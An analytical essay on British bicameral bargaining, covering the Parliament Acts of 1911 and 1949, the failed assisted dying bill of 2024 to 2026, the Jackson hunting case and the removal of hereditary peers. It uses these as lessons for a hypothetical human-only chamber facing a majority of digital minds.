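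In Tsebelis and Money's *The process of intercameral bargaining* (1997), impatience has several sources. Legislators want to look efficient, they may need to end a crisis, and they may worry that supporters will desert the bill. The simple formula covers the first two through d and the last through p. But it leaves out the exchange of offers, so it gives only the maximum the government should concede. Their model also predicts where the two houses will settle.

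Tsebelis and Money's *Bicameral Negotiations* (1995) tests its model on France from 1959 to 1986. French bills go back and forth between the National Assembly and the Senate, and the government can eventually ask the Assembly to decide alone. In 1974 the Senate won many concessions on a reform of state radio and television that took only ten days to pass. The year before, it had failed to get what it wanted on a bill about commerce and crafts. The 1974 case suggests that a chamber can gain a lot without causing a long delay if the other side is in enough of a hurry.

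The model also predicts longer disputes when one house does not know how impatient the other is. Tsebelis and Money's *The outcomes of intercameral bargaining* (1997) tests this in France, where the Senate's party balance stayed fairly steady while the Assembly's changed a great deal. The data fit the prediction, but the measure of impatience was crude. It relied on the strength and breadth of the governing coalition, although the same government can be much more impatient to pass some bills than others.

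Delay is most useful against a government that might lose its majority or back down. This is a serious weakness for a human-only chamber, because if digital minds permanently outnumbered humans and broadly agreed about a bill, p would be close to zero. With d still at 0.9, the majority should concede at most about 10 out of 100 to avoid a year's wait, and a more patient majority should concede less.

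### The assisted dying bill of 2024 to 2026

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to end their lives if two doctors and an expert panel approved. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill on 16 October 2024, after coming first in the ballot that gives backbenchers time for their own bills. The government was neutral, and MPs had a free vote, meaning that parties did not tell them how to vote.

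The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* gives the main dates. MPs approved the bill at second reading on 29 November 2024, by 330 votes to 275, and passed it at third reading on 20 June 2025 with a majority of only 23. The Lords gave it a second reading in September after two days of debate, and a select committee then took evidence. Peers began detailed work on the clauses on 14 November. They tabled more than 1,200 amendments and had not finished after 14 days in committee when time ran out in April 2026. The bill fell because a private member's bill cannot carry over into a new session.

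Many of the bill's supporters saw this as obstruction by unelected peers. Leadbeater said peers had acted undemocratically by tabling so many amendments that the bill stalled. Kit Malthouse, an MP who also backed the bill, blamed "a small group of unelected zealots" and said the Lords had disgraced Parliament.

*The fall of the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, a post on the legal blog Public Law for Everyone, largely defends the Lords. Many MPs had made clear that they voted for the bill assuming peers would examine it further. The bill had reached Parliament without a public consultation or the policy papers that often precede a government bill. It was not in the governing party's manifesto, so it was not protected by the Salisbury convention, under which peers do not vote down manifesto bills. If MPs still wanted the bill, they could pass it again and use the Parliament Act. The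 post accepts, however, that tactics played a part.

Both views have some merit. Lord Falconer, who was in charge of the bill in the Lords, tabled 77 amendments himself, so even its supporters thought the text needed work. But the Lords agreed to only three amendments in the whole session, according to England and Fox, and never reached a final vote. Whatever individual peers intended, this was a poor result for seven months of scrutiny. Peers who thought the bill was beyond repair could have voted it down at second reading.

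### The attempt to use the Parliament Act

Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, came second in the next ballot and reintroduced the bill on 17 June 2026, according to Bone (2026), in *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*. Her bill had to match the text of June 2025. The required one-year interval had already ended on 29 November 2025, while the earlier bill was still in committee in the Lords.

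Nobody had ever used the Parliament Act for a private member's bill. The Act allows it, and in 1911 MPs voted down an amendment that would have limited the procedure to government bills. But backbenchers do not control the Commons timetable. MPs had recently tried and failed to pass two private members' bills, each in identical form in two successive sessions, one for a referendum on the European Union and the other for a ban on importing hunting trophies.

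Critics said that MPs had to choose between a flawed text and losing the use of the Parliament Act. *Must MPs choose between improving the assisted dying bill* (England, 2026) answered that the Commons could send up improvements as suggested amendments, including some of Falconer's 77. Peers would have found a short list of suggestions much harder to talk out than hundreds of ordinary amendments. The government would have had to provide the time, but England thought it could do so and stay neutral on assisted dying. Even then, the Lords could have refused the suggestions, leaving MPs with the unimproved text.

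England and Fox expected the session, which began in May 2026, to last about a year. If peers had again used up the session without passing the bill, it would have become law around May 2027, nearly two years after MPs first passed it.

The bill did not get that far, because MPs rejected it at second reading on 11 September 2026 by 286 votes to 270. Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, calls the result somewhat surprising, since the Commons had backed assisted dying twice before. Opponents said that the bill could expose vulnerable people to pressure and lacked safeguards for disabled people. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, said that he was wrong as often as he was right when judging whether a patient had six months to live.

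The bill received 60 fewer votes in favour and 11 more against than at its second reading in November 2024. Its defeat therefore owed more to lost support than to increased opposition. These totals do not show which MPs switched sides, which stayed away, or why.

Because the Lords had not passed the bill, opponents got another vote in the Commons. The delay itself may not have changed anyone's mind. Debates in the Lords may have persuaded some MPs, as may medical bodies such as the Royal College of Psychiatrists, which had raised serious concerns. Party leaders may also have influenced MPs. LifeNews' *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026), a report by the campaign group Right to Life UK, claims that the leaders of Labour, the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed the bill. But MPs had a free vote, and the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not vote because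 he wanted to avoid unduly influencing the result.

The Parliament Act may also have made some MPs more cautious. In 2025 they could vote for an imperfect bill and expect the Lords to improve it, but in 2026 they knew the same text might become law unchanged.

Edwards said after the vote that assisted dying would still come one day. Because the Act requires the Commons to pass a bill in two successive sessions, supporters who wanted to override the Lords would have to start the procedure over.

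## How the 1911 Act was used to shorten the delay in 1949

In 1949 a Labour government cut the time the Lords could delay a bill from two years to one, which is why they could hold up the hunting and assisted dying bills for only a year. The peers voted against the cut three times, but the Commons passed it without their consent under the Parliament Act of 1911, which had itself set the two-year delay.

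### Steel and the election timetable

Labour won the 1945 election under Clement Attlee and began to nationalise industries. The Conservatives still dominated the Lords but were cautious. From 1945 to 1947 the peers rejected none of the nationalisation bills, according to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005). They suggested useful technical changes and dropped any that the Commons refused.

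Ministers expected more resistance from the Lords over iron and steel. The Commons could override the Lords only two years after a bill's second reading, and the next election had to take place by July 1950. The Lords could therefore delay any bill that had its second reading after July 1948 until after the election. This included the steel bill, which did not reach the Commons until October 1948.

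Herbert Morrison, the minister who introduced the bill to shorten the delay, told MPs that the 1911 Act was meant to end a Parliament's effective life for controversial laws after three of its five years (Hansard, *Parliament Bill*). He added that the home secretary of the time had said so. That home secretary was Winston Churchill, who led the opposition when Morrison spoke.

Morrison's bill had its second reading on 11 November 1947, early enough for the Commons to override the Lords by the end of 1949. The *Parliament Act 1949* (UK Parliament, 1949) backdated the shorter timetable to the start of the session in which Morrison's bill began. If the Lords had already rejected the steel bill twice by the time the new Act passed, that bill could go straight for royal assent. But the backdating did not cover Morrison's bill itself, which had to meet the old conditions.

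In an amendment recorded in Hansard, the Conservatives argued that the bill had no mandate, that nobody had complained about how the Lords used their powers, and that the bill did nothing about who sat in the house. They had a point about the mandate, because Labour had told voters in 1945 that it would not let the Lords thwart the will of the people but had not asked for authority to reform the house. But if ministers had waited for the peers to reject the steel bill, it would have been too late to act before the election.

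### The talks of 1948

The Lords began debating the bill in January 1948 and broke off in February so that party leaders could look for a compromise. Labour insisted that any discussion of the Lords' powers be about giving the houses reasonable time to consider bills and settle their differences (Hansard, 1948). It also required the peers to pass or reject the bill before the session ended, so that the talks could not delay the bill's timetable.

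The Conservatives wanted the Lords to be able to delay a bill for twelve months after its third reading in the Commons. Labour offered nine months after third reading or a year after second reading, whichever was longer. The two proposals differed by three months for a bill that took at least that long to get from second to third reading. For a quicker bill, they differed by the time between the two readings, which was 29 days for Morrison's bill.

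The Spectator (1948) argued that it was deplorable to start a constitutional conflict over so little, especially as the party leaders had agreed in principle on who should sit in a reformed house. But a textbook account quoted by the House of Lords Library suggests that the parties disagreed about the purpose of the delay. Labour wanted to give the Commons time to think again, while the Conservatives wanted to give voters time to hear the arguments and form a view, though not necessarily at an election. The Conservative position was a milder version of Salisbury's case against Home Rule in 1893.

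When the talks failed, the peers were left with a shorter delay than Labour had offered. The 1949 Act guaranteed only one year from second reading. For the assisted dying bill, that year ended on 29 November 2025, whereas Labour's offer would have extended the delay until 20 March 2026. The agreement on membership also lapsed.

### Three rejections

The bill went through the Commons three times. The dates below come from House of Lords Library and the votes from Evans.

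| Session | Commons second reading | Commons third reading | Lords' vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 11 November 1947 | 10 December 1947 | June 1948, 177 to 81 |
| Autumn 1948 | 20 September 1948 | 21 September 1948 | 23 September 1948, 204 to 34 |
| 1948–49 | 31 October 1949 | 14 November 1949 | 29 November 1949, 110 to 17 |

The 1911 Act required three sessions but set no minimum length for them, so the government held an extra one solely for this bill, from 14 September to 25 October 1948. That was just long enough for the bill to spend the required month in the Lords.

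The government could not shorten the two-year wait in the same way. MPs gave the bill its final third reading on 14 November 1949, two years and three days after the vote of 11 November 1947, and it became law on 16 December.

By then the houses had settled the steel bill by postponing the takeover until after the election. The minister's speech in Hansard's *Iron and Steel Bill* explains that the government could accept this because the bill would become law at once, including its rules on what owners could do with steelworks and other assets before the transfer. So the government never needed the shorter delay for the bill that had prompted it, and no government relied on it to override the Lords until 1991.

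### The objection that a limited power cannot enlarge itself

In 1955 the constitutional lawyer H. W. R. Wade argued that laws made without the Lords were a lesser kind of law. Other academics used his argument to question whether the 1949 Act was valid. Their reasoning went like this:

1. A full Act of Parliament needs the consent of the monarch, the Lords and the Commons.
2. A law made without the Lords is valid only because the 1911 Act allows it.
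3. The monarch and the Commons are therefore delegates, like ministers who make rules under powers that an Act gives them.
4. Delegates cannot widen their own powers unless the original Act lets them, and the 1911 Act contains no such permission.

If this was right, the 1949 Act was invalid, and so was every Act that depended on its shorter timetable. Lord Nicholls, a judge who later rejected the argument, summarized it in an opinion that appears in *Lecture Notes* (2011). On this view, the Commons could no more extend its own power than a man could lift himself by his bootstraps.

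Other lawyers replied that in 1911 Parliament had given itself a second way of making law, not appointed a delegate. Lord Goodhart told the Lords in 2001 that Parliament had changed the royal succession in 1700, and nobody thought that laws approved by later monarchs were second-class. He also pointed out that the Commons had used the 1911 Act to pass the Welsh Church Act of 1914, which removed the Welsh bishops from the Lords. If the procedure could not be used to change the Lords, those bishops would still be entitled to their seats.

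In the same debate Lord Donaldson, a former senior judge who thought the 1949 Act was flawed, predicted that a hunting ban would probably bring the question to court.

### The hunting case

Members of the Countryside Alliance, which campaigned for hunting, challenged the Hunting Act of 2004 in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General*. They argued that the ban was invalid because the Commons had passed it on the 1949 timetable. On 13 October 2005, nine law lords, sitting as what was then the country's highest court, unanimously held that the 1949 Act and the Hunting Act were both valid.

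British courts do not normally ask whether an Act of Parliament is valid. Lord Bingham (2005), in *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)*, explained that this case was different because the hunters were asking whether the 1949 Act was an Act at all, not complaining about how Parliament had conducted its business. He added that if the courts did not answer that question, nobody could.

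Bingham then rejected the idea of delegation. Under the 1911 Act, a bill that meets the conditions shall "become an Act of Parliament", a phrase that lawyers use only for full Acts. A Commons resolution of April 1910 had used the vaguer words "become Law", and he thought the only reason for the change was to rule out the hunters' argument. He also held that the 1911 Act had not delegated anyone's power to the Commons, because its purpose was to restrict the Lords.

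The hunters also had some support in the wording that a bill must carry when it passes without the Lords. Its opening words must state that it passes under the authority of the Parliament Acts, which makes the bill look like a rule that depends on a higher law. Bingham answered that the usual opening words mention the Lords' consent, so a bill without that consent needed different ones.

On 24 April 1911 MPs voted down an amendment to keep any "Bill for modifying this Act" out of the new procedure for passing bills without the Lords' consent. Asquith told them that he did not want to restrict a future House of Commons if experience showed that the Act needed changing. In June a peer proposed a similar amendment, explained that it would stop the Commons from shortening the two-year delay, and then withdrew it. Members of both houses therefore had good reason to know that the Commons might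 one day use the Act to cut the delay.

Lord Hope put more weight on what had happened since 1949. Governments of both main parties had used the shorter timetable, and both houses had later passed laws that treated the resulting Acts as valid. He did not think a court could ignore this.

### Modest and fundamental changes

The Court of Appeal had also upheld the Hunting Act, but on narrower grounds. It held that the Commons could use the 1911 procedure to make "relatively modest" changes to the procedure itself, such as cutting the delay from two years to one, but not to fundamentally change the relationship between the houses. This limit would have given the Lords some protection, because a government could not have kept cutting the delay until none was left.

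None of the law lords accepted this test. Bingham noted that neither side had argued for it. Everyone in 1911 knew that the Liberals wanted the Act in order to pass Irish Home Rule and end the Church of England's official status in Wales. Both were fundamental changes, and MPs had repeatedly refused to exempt such bills from the Act. Bingham also thought the test was far too vague for a Speaker to apply when certifying a bill. He considered the 1949 cut to the delay substantial, so the 1949 Act might have failed the Court of Appeal's test, even though that court had upheld it.

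### Removing the five-year bar in two steps

The Commons cannot use the procedure for a bill that extends a Parliament beyond five years. But it might first use the procedure to delete that exclusion from the 1911 Act, and then use it again to pass a bill postponing the election. Neither bill would breach the wording of the rule. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, argued that this would be lawful in principle, although he conceded that the point was open to dispute.

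Bingham agreed with him. Nothing in the 1911 Act prevented the exclusion from being amended, and an Act passed without the Lords had the same legal force as any other. He thought a government was unlikely ever to try amending the exclusion, partly because voters and MPs would object, and partly because the European Convention on Human Rights requires elections at reasonable intervals.

Nicholls replied that Parliament had forbidden the Commons to extend its own life, and that the ban would be useless if the Commons could get round it in two steps instead of one. Four other judges agreed, giving this view a majority. But the court did not need to settle this question to decide the case, so their remarks do not bind later courts.

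Nicholls had the better argument. An ordinary override takes at least 13 months, so on Bingham's reading the Commons could remove the exclusion for bills extending Parliament beyond five years, then pass such a bill, in a little over two years. Hope imagined the two bills running side by side. A backdating clause like the one in the 1949 Act might make this possible, and the exclusion would then add hardly any delay. Nicholls's reading also fits the history, because in 1911 MPs agreed to protect the five-year limit but refused to protect the rest of the Act. A court can therefore consistently protect the limit while letting the Commons shorten the Lords' delay.

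The Lords rarely have the chance to use this veto. *1911 Parliament Act and the House of Lords* (Hayman, 2011) reports that the Fixed-term Parliaments Bill of 2011 was the first bill since November 1944 to which it applied.

### Whether the Commons could abolish the Lords

Goldsmith told the court that the government might want to use the procedure to change the membership of the Lords. Lord Steyn saw that, by the same logic, a government could abolish the house. He accepted that "strict legalism" might support this, but it deeply troubled him. He worried even more that a government could abolish judicial review, the courts' power to decide whether ministers have acted lawfully, and thought judges might have to refuse to recognise such a law.

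The table summarises the judges' views, using the accounts by House of Lords Library and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel.

| Judge | Removing the five-year bar in two steps | Other limits on the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Bingham | Lawful | None |
| Nicholls | Unlawful | None |
| Steyn | Unlawful | Possibly for abolishing the Lords or judicial review |
| Hope | Unlawful | Courts have a part in setting limits, but the Commons must judge how far to go |
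| Hale | Unlawful | Courts might reject an attempt to put government action beyond their reach |
| Carswell | Unlawful | Perhaps, but very hard to define |
| Rodger | Left open | Left open |
| Brown | Left open | Would not approve abolition of the Lords in advance |
| Walker | No view | No view |

Bingham and Nicholls most clearly supported a power to abolish the Lords. Lady Hale came close to their view, since she thought the procedure covered any constitutional change except extending a Parliament's term. No judge held that abolition would be unlawful.

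Some academics have argued that it would be. O. Hood Phillips thought that the 1911 Act took the existence of a second chamber for granted, since the procedure applies only when the Lords have rejected a bill. But the Lords would still exist when they rejected a bill to abolish their house, so that condition could be met. The Act's preamble supports him better, because it states an intention to replace the Lords with a chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis". This suggests that Parliament expected a second chamber of some kind, though a preamble is weak evidence against the words "any Public Bill".

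Lawyers have also disagreed about less drastic reforms. The coalition government of 2010 to 2015 drafted a bill for a mostly elected second chamber and believed it could pass the bill under the Parliament Acts. Lord Morris told a parliamentary committee that he doubted this, but Goldsmith and another leading barrister, Lord Pannick, agreed with the government.

A government might achieve the same effect as abolishing the Lords by cutting the delay from a year to a few weeks. Once the judges had rejected the distinction between modest and fundamental changes, little in their reasoning would stop the Commons from doing this. Carswell thought such a cut so unlikely as to be "purely theoretical". He was relying on governments to show restraint, since he could not say whether there was a legal limit or where it lay.

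### Entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a provision harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a special majority or the consent of those it protects. The Lords' power of delay was not entrenched, so the Commons could shorten it by the procedure it later used to ban hunting. The hedgers had given way in 1911 partly to keep a two-year delay, but a determined Commons had to wait the full two years only once, to pass the bill that shortened the delay.

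The peers might have got better terms at the private conference of 1910, where the Liberals were willing to exempt from joint sittings any bill that changed the agreement itself. But the talks failed over Home Rule, and the Parliament Act contained no such exemption.

In January 2000 a royal commission under Lord Wakeham recommended closing what it called a loophole. Parliament would add the words "to amend this Act or" to the exclusion for bills that extend a Parliament. The Commons could not then use the procedure to delete those words, since they would be part of the Act, or to remove the five-year bar in two steps.

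Donaldson's bill of 2000 went further. It would have confirmed that the 1949 Act was valid and, in return, barred the Commons from using the procedure to change the Parliament Acts or the constitution and powers of the Lords. The bill passed the Lords but lapsed when the 2001 election was called. The government did not take up Wakeham's proposal either.

Lord Williams, then attorney general, opposed Donaldson's bill because peers with such a veto could block any reform of their own house, however many elections the government won on the issue. This objection is serious because entrenchment would protect the Lords' powers whether the peers used them well or badly, and voters could not remove the peers.

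It is also uncertain whether Wakeham's words would have worked. Experts advised the commission that the wording would work, and Nicholls's reasoning supports that advice. But Bingham remarked that even an express ban on amending the 1911 Act could not bind a later Parliament. Even if the peers' consent became essential, a government could try to get it by creating new peers, as Asquith had threatened to do.

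A human-only chamber would face the same problem. Suppose a constitution gave it a veto over laws that affect humans, but let the other house amend the constitution alone. A digital majority could then remove the veto by amendment. To be secure, the chamber would need a veto over changes to its powers, its membership and the amendment rule. If humans agreed to replace the chamber's veto with a power to delay laws, they would also have to protect the length of the delay, or the majority could use the new procedure to shorten it.

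## How hereditary members were removed in 1999 and 2026

The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 reduced the powers of the House of Lords but did not remove its hereditary members. Most of them left in 1999, and the last left in April 2026. Both times, the peers accepted the change after the government agreed to let some of those affected remain.

In the preamble to the 1911 Act, the Liberal government had promised eventually to replace the Lords with a chamber on a "popular instead of hereditary basis". Russell (2023), in *House of Lords reform: navigating the obstacles*, writes that some Liberal ministers wanted elections and others did not, and the promise was not carried out. In 1918 a cross-party commission under Lord Bryce failed to agree on who should sit in a new chamber. The Labour government elected in 1945 could not agree either, so its 1949 Act dealt only with the Lords' power to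 delay bills.

In *The concessions behind the 1911 Parliament Act*, Pack sees 1911 as a bargain in which the peers gave up their veto and kept both the hereditary basis of the house and its permanent Conservative majority. He thinks later peers learned from this that small changes could prevent large ones. "Bargain" is a generous word, since the hedgers were responding to an ultimatum. But Pack is right that the peers lost a power and kept their seats, and for almost half a century no government changed the rule that a noble title carried a seat.

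### Life peers and disclaimed titles

Until 1958 the Crown could normally add a member to the Lords only by creating a title that would pass to his heirs. The law lords were the main exception. By 1957 the house had 860 members, and half of them held hereditary titles created in the 20th century, according to a study that Russell cites.

The Life Peerages Act of 1958, passed by a Conservative government, let the Crown give anyone a title and a seat for life. It also admitted women for the first time. Pack says the aim was to revive a house whose hereditary members were losing interest and attending less often. Life peerages soon became the standard way to appoint new members.

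The 1958 Act took nothing from hereditary peers, which helps to explain why it passed. But it made the house easier for a prime minister to change, because later governments could add supporters as life peers without the risk that their seats would pass to heirs with different politics.

The Peerage Act of 1963 dealt with the opposite problem, people who had inherited a seat in the Lords and did not want it. Peers could not sit in the Commons, so Tony Benn, a Labour MP, lost his seat when his father, Viscount Stansgate, died in 1960. Benn won the by-election, but a court gave the seat to the Conservative he had beaten. The Act let peers give up their titles for life, although their heirs could still inherit them. The Earl of Home used it a few months later to move to the Commons as prime minister.

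The Act also brought more hereditary members into the Lords. It admitted women who held hereditary titles in their own right, and it gave a seat to every Scottish peer. Previously, the Scottish peers had elected sixteen of their number to sit.

In 1968 Harold Wilson's Labour government tried to change the Lords' membership and powers together. Under its plan, most sitting hereditary peers could have stayed for life and spoken in debates but not voted, and their heirs would have had no seats. The leaders of the main parties had worked out much of it together.

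Some Labour MPs, including Michael Foot, opposed the bill because they wanted to abolish the Lords, and others because they liked the house as it was. Between them they kept the bill in committee in the Commons for so long that Wilson withdrew it in 1969, and governments left the subject alone for decades.

### The bargain of 1999

Tony Blair's Labour government, elected in 1997, tried to avoid Wilson's difficulty by splitting the reform in two. It would first remove the hereditary peers and then make the house "more democratic and representative", though it had not yet worked out how. Kelso (2011) explains that ministers thought they could unite the party behind a plan for the second stage after removing the hereditary peers, the least democratic part of the chamber.

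Labour also had a strong party interest in the first stage. Of the 640 hereditary peers registered to attend just before the change, 301 were Conservatives, 19 were Labour and 217 were Crossbenchers, who belong to no party group, according to Russell (2010).

The government had a large majority in the Commons, which passed the bill by 340 votes to 132 in March 1999, but it did not control the Lords. Viscount Cranborne, the Conservative leader in the Lords, and Alastair Goodlad, a former Conservative chief whip in the Commons, began secret talks with the government. According to PoliticsHome, they warned Lord Irvine, the lord chancellor, that removing every hereditary peer would mean using the Parliament Act and waiting another year. Irvine then suggested that some might stay for the time being.

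Cranborne had made the deal behind the back of his party leader, William Hague. On 2 December 1998 Hague tried to embarrass Blair in the Commons by asking whether he was happy for nearly a hundred hereditary peers to keep sitting after the bill became law. According to UK Parliament, Blair began his answer by saying he was delighted. Hague sacked Cranborne the same day, but the deal survived.

The deal went into the bill as the Weatherill amendment, named after the former Commons Speaker who moved it. According to UK Parliament's *Hereditary Peers removed*, it let 92 hereditary peers stay until the second stage of reform. Two of them held ceremonial offices, the earl marshal and the lord great chamberlain. The whole house elected 15 to serve in posts such as deputy speaker. The hereditary peers in each group chose the other 75: 42 Conservatives, 28 Crossbenchers, three Liberal Democrats and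 two Labour members.

UK Parliament's *House of Lords Act 1999* records that total membership fell from 1,330 to 669. The Conservatives lost around 250 hereditary members who had registered to attend, and Labour lost fewer than 20. Neither party had a majority afterwards, and the smaller house became more willing to challenge governments. The Conservatives no longer had a permanent lead over Labour, although by Russell's count they led by around 265 members to 175 in early 2023.

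Both sides gained from the deal. The government removed almost nine in ten hereditary peers without having to override the Lords. The peers kept 92 seats, with no fixed end date, in exchange for a year's power of delay that would have run out anyway.

### By-elections for hereditary peers

Irvine had presented the 92 hereditary peers as a guarantee that the second stage of reform would come, because no Labour government would want to leave them in the Lords. But the second stage never came, and the rules for replacing these peers kept their number from falling.

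When a hereditary member died or retired, a by-election filled the seat, which kept the number of hereditary members from shrinking year by year. The candidates were other people with hereditary titles. Usually only the hereditary members of the Lords in the departing member's own group could vote, but the whole house voted to fill the 15 official posts.

Some of these electorates were tiny. When a Liberal Democrat seat fell vacant in 2016, seven candidates stood and three people could vote. All three chose Viscount Thurso, who had lost his seat in the Lords in 1999 and had since been an MP.

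The by-elections also kept the group almost entirely male, since most hereditary titles pass only to men. All 85 hereditary members on 10 March 2026 were men, according to the House of Lords Library. The youngest was 39 and the oldest 95.

### Why plans for an elected chamber failed

Wakeham's royal commission proposed in 2000 that voters should elect a minority of the members. Many people thought this timid, and resistance from backbench MPs stopped the government from introducing a bill. In February 2003 MPs rejected every option put to them, including abolition of the Lords, a half-elected house and a fully elected one. Peers also rejected a half-elected house, by 322 votes to 84, according to UK Parliament's division list.

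In 2007 the Commons narrowly supported a house with 80% of its members elected, but Labour was still divided and no bill followed. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took up a very similar plan in 2012. Over several elections, its bill would have replaced almost all existing members with 360 elected members, serving single 15-year terms, and 90 appointed members.

MPs gave this bill a second reading by 462 votes to 124, but 91 Conservatives voted against their own government. The next step was a programme motion, which sets a timetable for debate. Without one, opponents could have talked for weeks, as they had in 1969. Labour supported the bill in principle but said it would vote with the rebels against the timetable. The government expected to lose, so it withdrew the bill.

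All this happened in the Commons. Peers had the most to lose from an elected chamber, but Russell concludes that the Lords have never been the main obstacle to one, and that most plans failed because of members on the government's own side. MPs who agree that the present membership is indefensible may still disagree about what should replace it, and some would rather keep a weak unelected house than create an elected one that could rival the Commons.

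The public has not pushed MPs strongly towards either an elected or an appointed house. In a 2006 poll for The Times, 72% agreed that voters should elect at least half the members, to give the house democratic legitimacy, and 75% agreed that it should remain mainly appointed, to keep it independent and expert. These statements contradict each other, so many people must have agreed with whichever argument they were given. A government could cite such figures in support of almost any plan, but they would do little to protect it against rebels in its own party.

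Smaller changes fared better. A 2005 Act moved the highest court out of the Lords and ended the appointment of law lords, and a 2014 Act let members retire. Russell finds that successful reforms are usually small ones that people have discussed for years and regard as overdue and temporary. The removal of the hereditary peers in 1999 changed half the house, but it fits this description and required agreement only about who should leave.

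### The Act of 2026

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to remove the remaining hereditary peers, and Keir Starmer's government introduced a bill to do so on 5 September 2024. The house had already agreed to pause the by-elections while it considered the question. The bill finished its passage through the Lords on 10 March 2026, received royal assent on 18 March and took effect when the session ended on 29 April.

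The central provision of the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* is a single line deleting the 1999 exception for 92 hereditary members. The Act also ends the Lords' role in deciding disputed claims to hereditary titles. Its opening words record the Lords' consent, so the Commons did not have to use the Parliament Act.

The government got that consent partly by offering life peerages. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the Lords, told the house on the last day of debate that the Conservatives and the Crossbenchers relied on the experience of their hereditary members, so each group would receive an agreed number of life peerages and could nominate people from inside or outside the house. Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026) describes this as a deal that ensured the bill could pass.

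Three hereditary members had received life peerages in December 2025, and the government announced another 26 on 12 May 2026. The table shows the outcome for each group, based on the House of Lords Library's list of members.

| Group | Hereditary members on 10 March 2026 | Given life peerages | Not given life peerages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44 | 15 | 29 |
| Crossbench | 31 | 10 | 21 |
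| Labour | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Liberal Democrat | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-affiliated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **85** | **29** | **56** |

Of the 56 without life peerages, four retired and one died before the session ended. The others included some long-serving members, such as the Earl of Caithness, who left after 56 years.

Several of the hereditary peers who stayed in 2026 had also faced removal in 1999. Lord Strathclyde, who had been Cranborne's chief whip during the 1998 talks, survived the 1999 removal and then received one of the new life peerages. Four others had lost their seats in 1999, returned through by-elections, and now kept their places. Tony Benn's son, who had inherited the Stansgate title and entered the Lords through a by-election, also became a life peer.

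The peers had a weaker bargaining position than in 1999. More than a year had passed since the Commons approved the bill at second reading, so the waiting period under the Parliament Act was already over. If the peers had not agreed to the bill before the session ended, MPs could have passed the same text again in the next session, which began in May 2026. The peers could have delayed the bill through that session too, but would probably have gained no more than another year.

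### Removal in return for exemptions

Each time hereditary peers have faced a serious loss, some or all of them have kept something.

| Change | What hereditary peers lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament Act 1911 | The veto | All their seats and their party's majority |
| Plan of 1968, never enacted | Their votes and their heirs' seats | The right to speak for life |
| House of Lords Act 1999 | About 660 seats | 92 seats, refilled by by-election |
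| Hereditary Peers Act 2026 | The last 85 seats | 29 life peerages |

Each reform left hereditary peers with less. After 1911 they could all still pass their seats to their heirs. After 1999 most could not, but hereditary peers kept a share of the house because another replaced each one who left. The life peerages of 2026 protect only the 29 people who received them, and when they die or retire, nothing will remain of the old right to sit by inheritance.

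The exemptions let governments avoid another year of argument in exchange for a few dozen seats. If the peers had refused, they would probably have lost everything a year later. They were in much the same position as the hedgers of 1911, except that the threat was now an ordinary legal procedure that nobody could mistake for a bluff.

Self-interest may also help explain these deals. The people negotiating them, and many of those voting on them, were deciding about their own seats. A member who expects to be exempt has less reason to fight for the principle or for his successors. The records don't show how much this affected any particular peer, and the Conservatives could reasonably argue that they needed experienced people to question ministers. But the members of any threatened chamber would face the same temptation. If a digital majority offered the sitting members of a human-only chamber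 places in whatever replaced it, they might accept terms that did little for other humans.

### Burnham's plans

Labour's manifesto also promised to replace the Lords with a chamber "more representative of the regions and nations". Its 2015 and 2019 manifestos had made similar pledges. Starmer did little to fulfil the promise, but Andy Burnham, who succeeded him as prime minister in July 2026, had long wanted such a change. Morgan (2026) notes in *Will Burnham govern by the book and have a written constitution* that *Head North*, Burnham's book with the Liverpool mayor Steve Rotheram, sets out a ten-point plan that includes a senate of the nations and regions.

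In June, while still campaigning for a seat in Parliament, Burnham said it was "quite scandalous" for half of the national legislature to be unelected. He proposed indirect election as a first stage, possibly linked to the 2029 general election, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Says He Is “Not Going To Hold Back”* (2026). Under indirect election, bodies such as councils or regional assemblies, rather than voters, choose the members. He also wanted a smaller house, partly to save money.

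His position may have softened since then. Bella Caledonia's *Burnham’s Democracy Project* (2026) observed in July that the language had shifted from abolishing the Lords to reforming it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) had warned in May that a Burnham government would face resistance to abolition from within the Labour party, where earlier plans for an elected house failed. Support from other parties is also uncertain. Andrew Rosindell, a Reform UK MP, said in October that he did not want "another elected chamber" (Barber, 2026, *Reform MP says the House of Lords does not need to be abolished*).

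Some critics would rather fix the appointments system. In *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, Horne (2026) draws on his experience as a lawyer for committees of both houses to argue that peers examine bills more carefully than MPs do because they don't have to deal with constituencies or elections. He thinks electing them would damage this work. He would cap the size of the house and give the commission that vets new peers the legal power to block unsuitable ones.

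Horne is persuasive about appointments. Starmer's government created 148 life peers, far more than the 85 hereditary members it set out to remove, and no law prevents a prime minister from appointing several hundred. Horne's case against elections is less complete, because it depends on how well the Lords revises bills and barely addresses the objection that nobody voted for its members.

A retirement age would change the membership much faster than the 2026 Act did. Labour promised that members would leave at the end of the Parliament in which they turned 80, but left this out of the Act. The House of Lords Library estimated in 2024 that 301 life peers would have reached 80 by the end of the current Parliament. The government has signalled that any further reform will probably come in small steps, according to *Calling time on hereditary peers?* (Parpworth, 2026).

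### The bill of Baroness Smith of Llanfaes

The most direct attempt to hold Labour to its promise has been the House of Lords (Alternative Second Chamber) Bill, introduced by Carmen Smith, Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, on 3 June 2026. She is a life peer from Plaid Cymru, a party that wants Welsh independence, and at 30 is the youngest member of the house. She had come sixth in the ballot for private members' bills.

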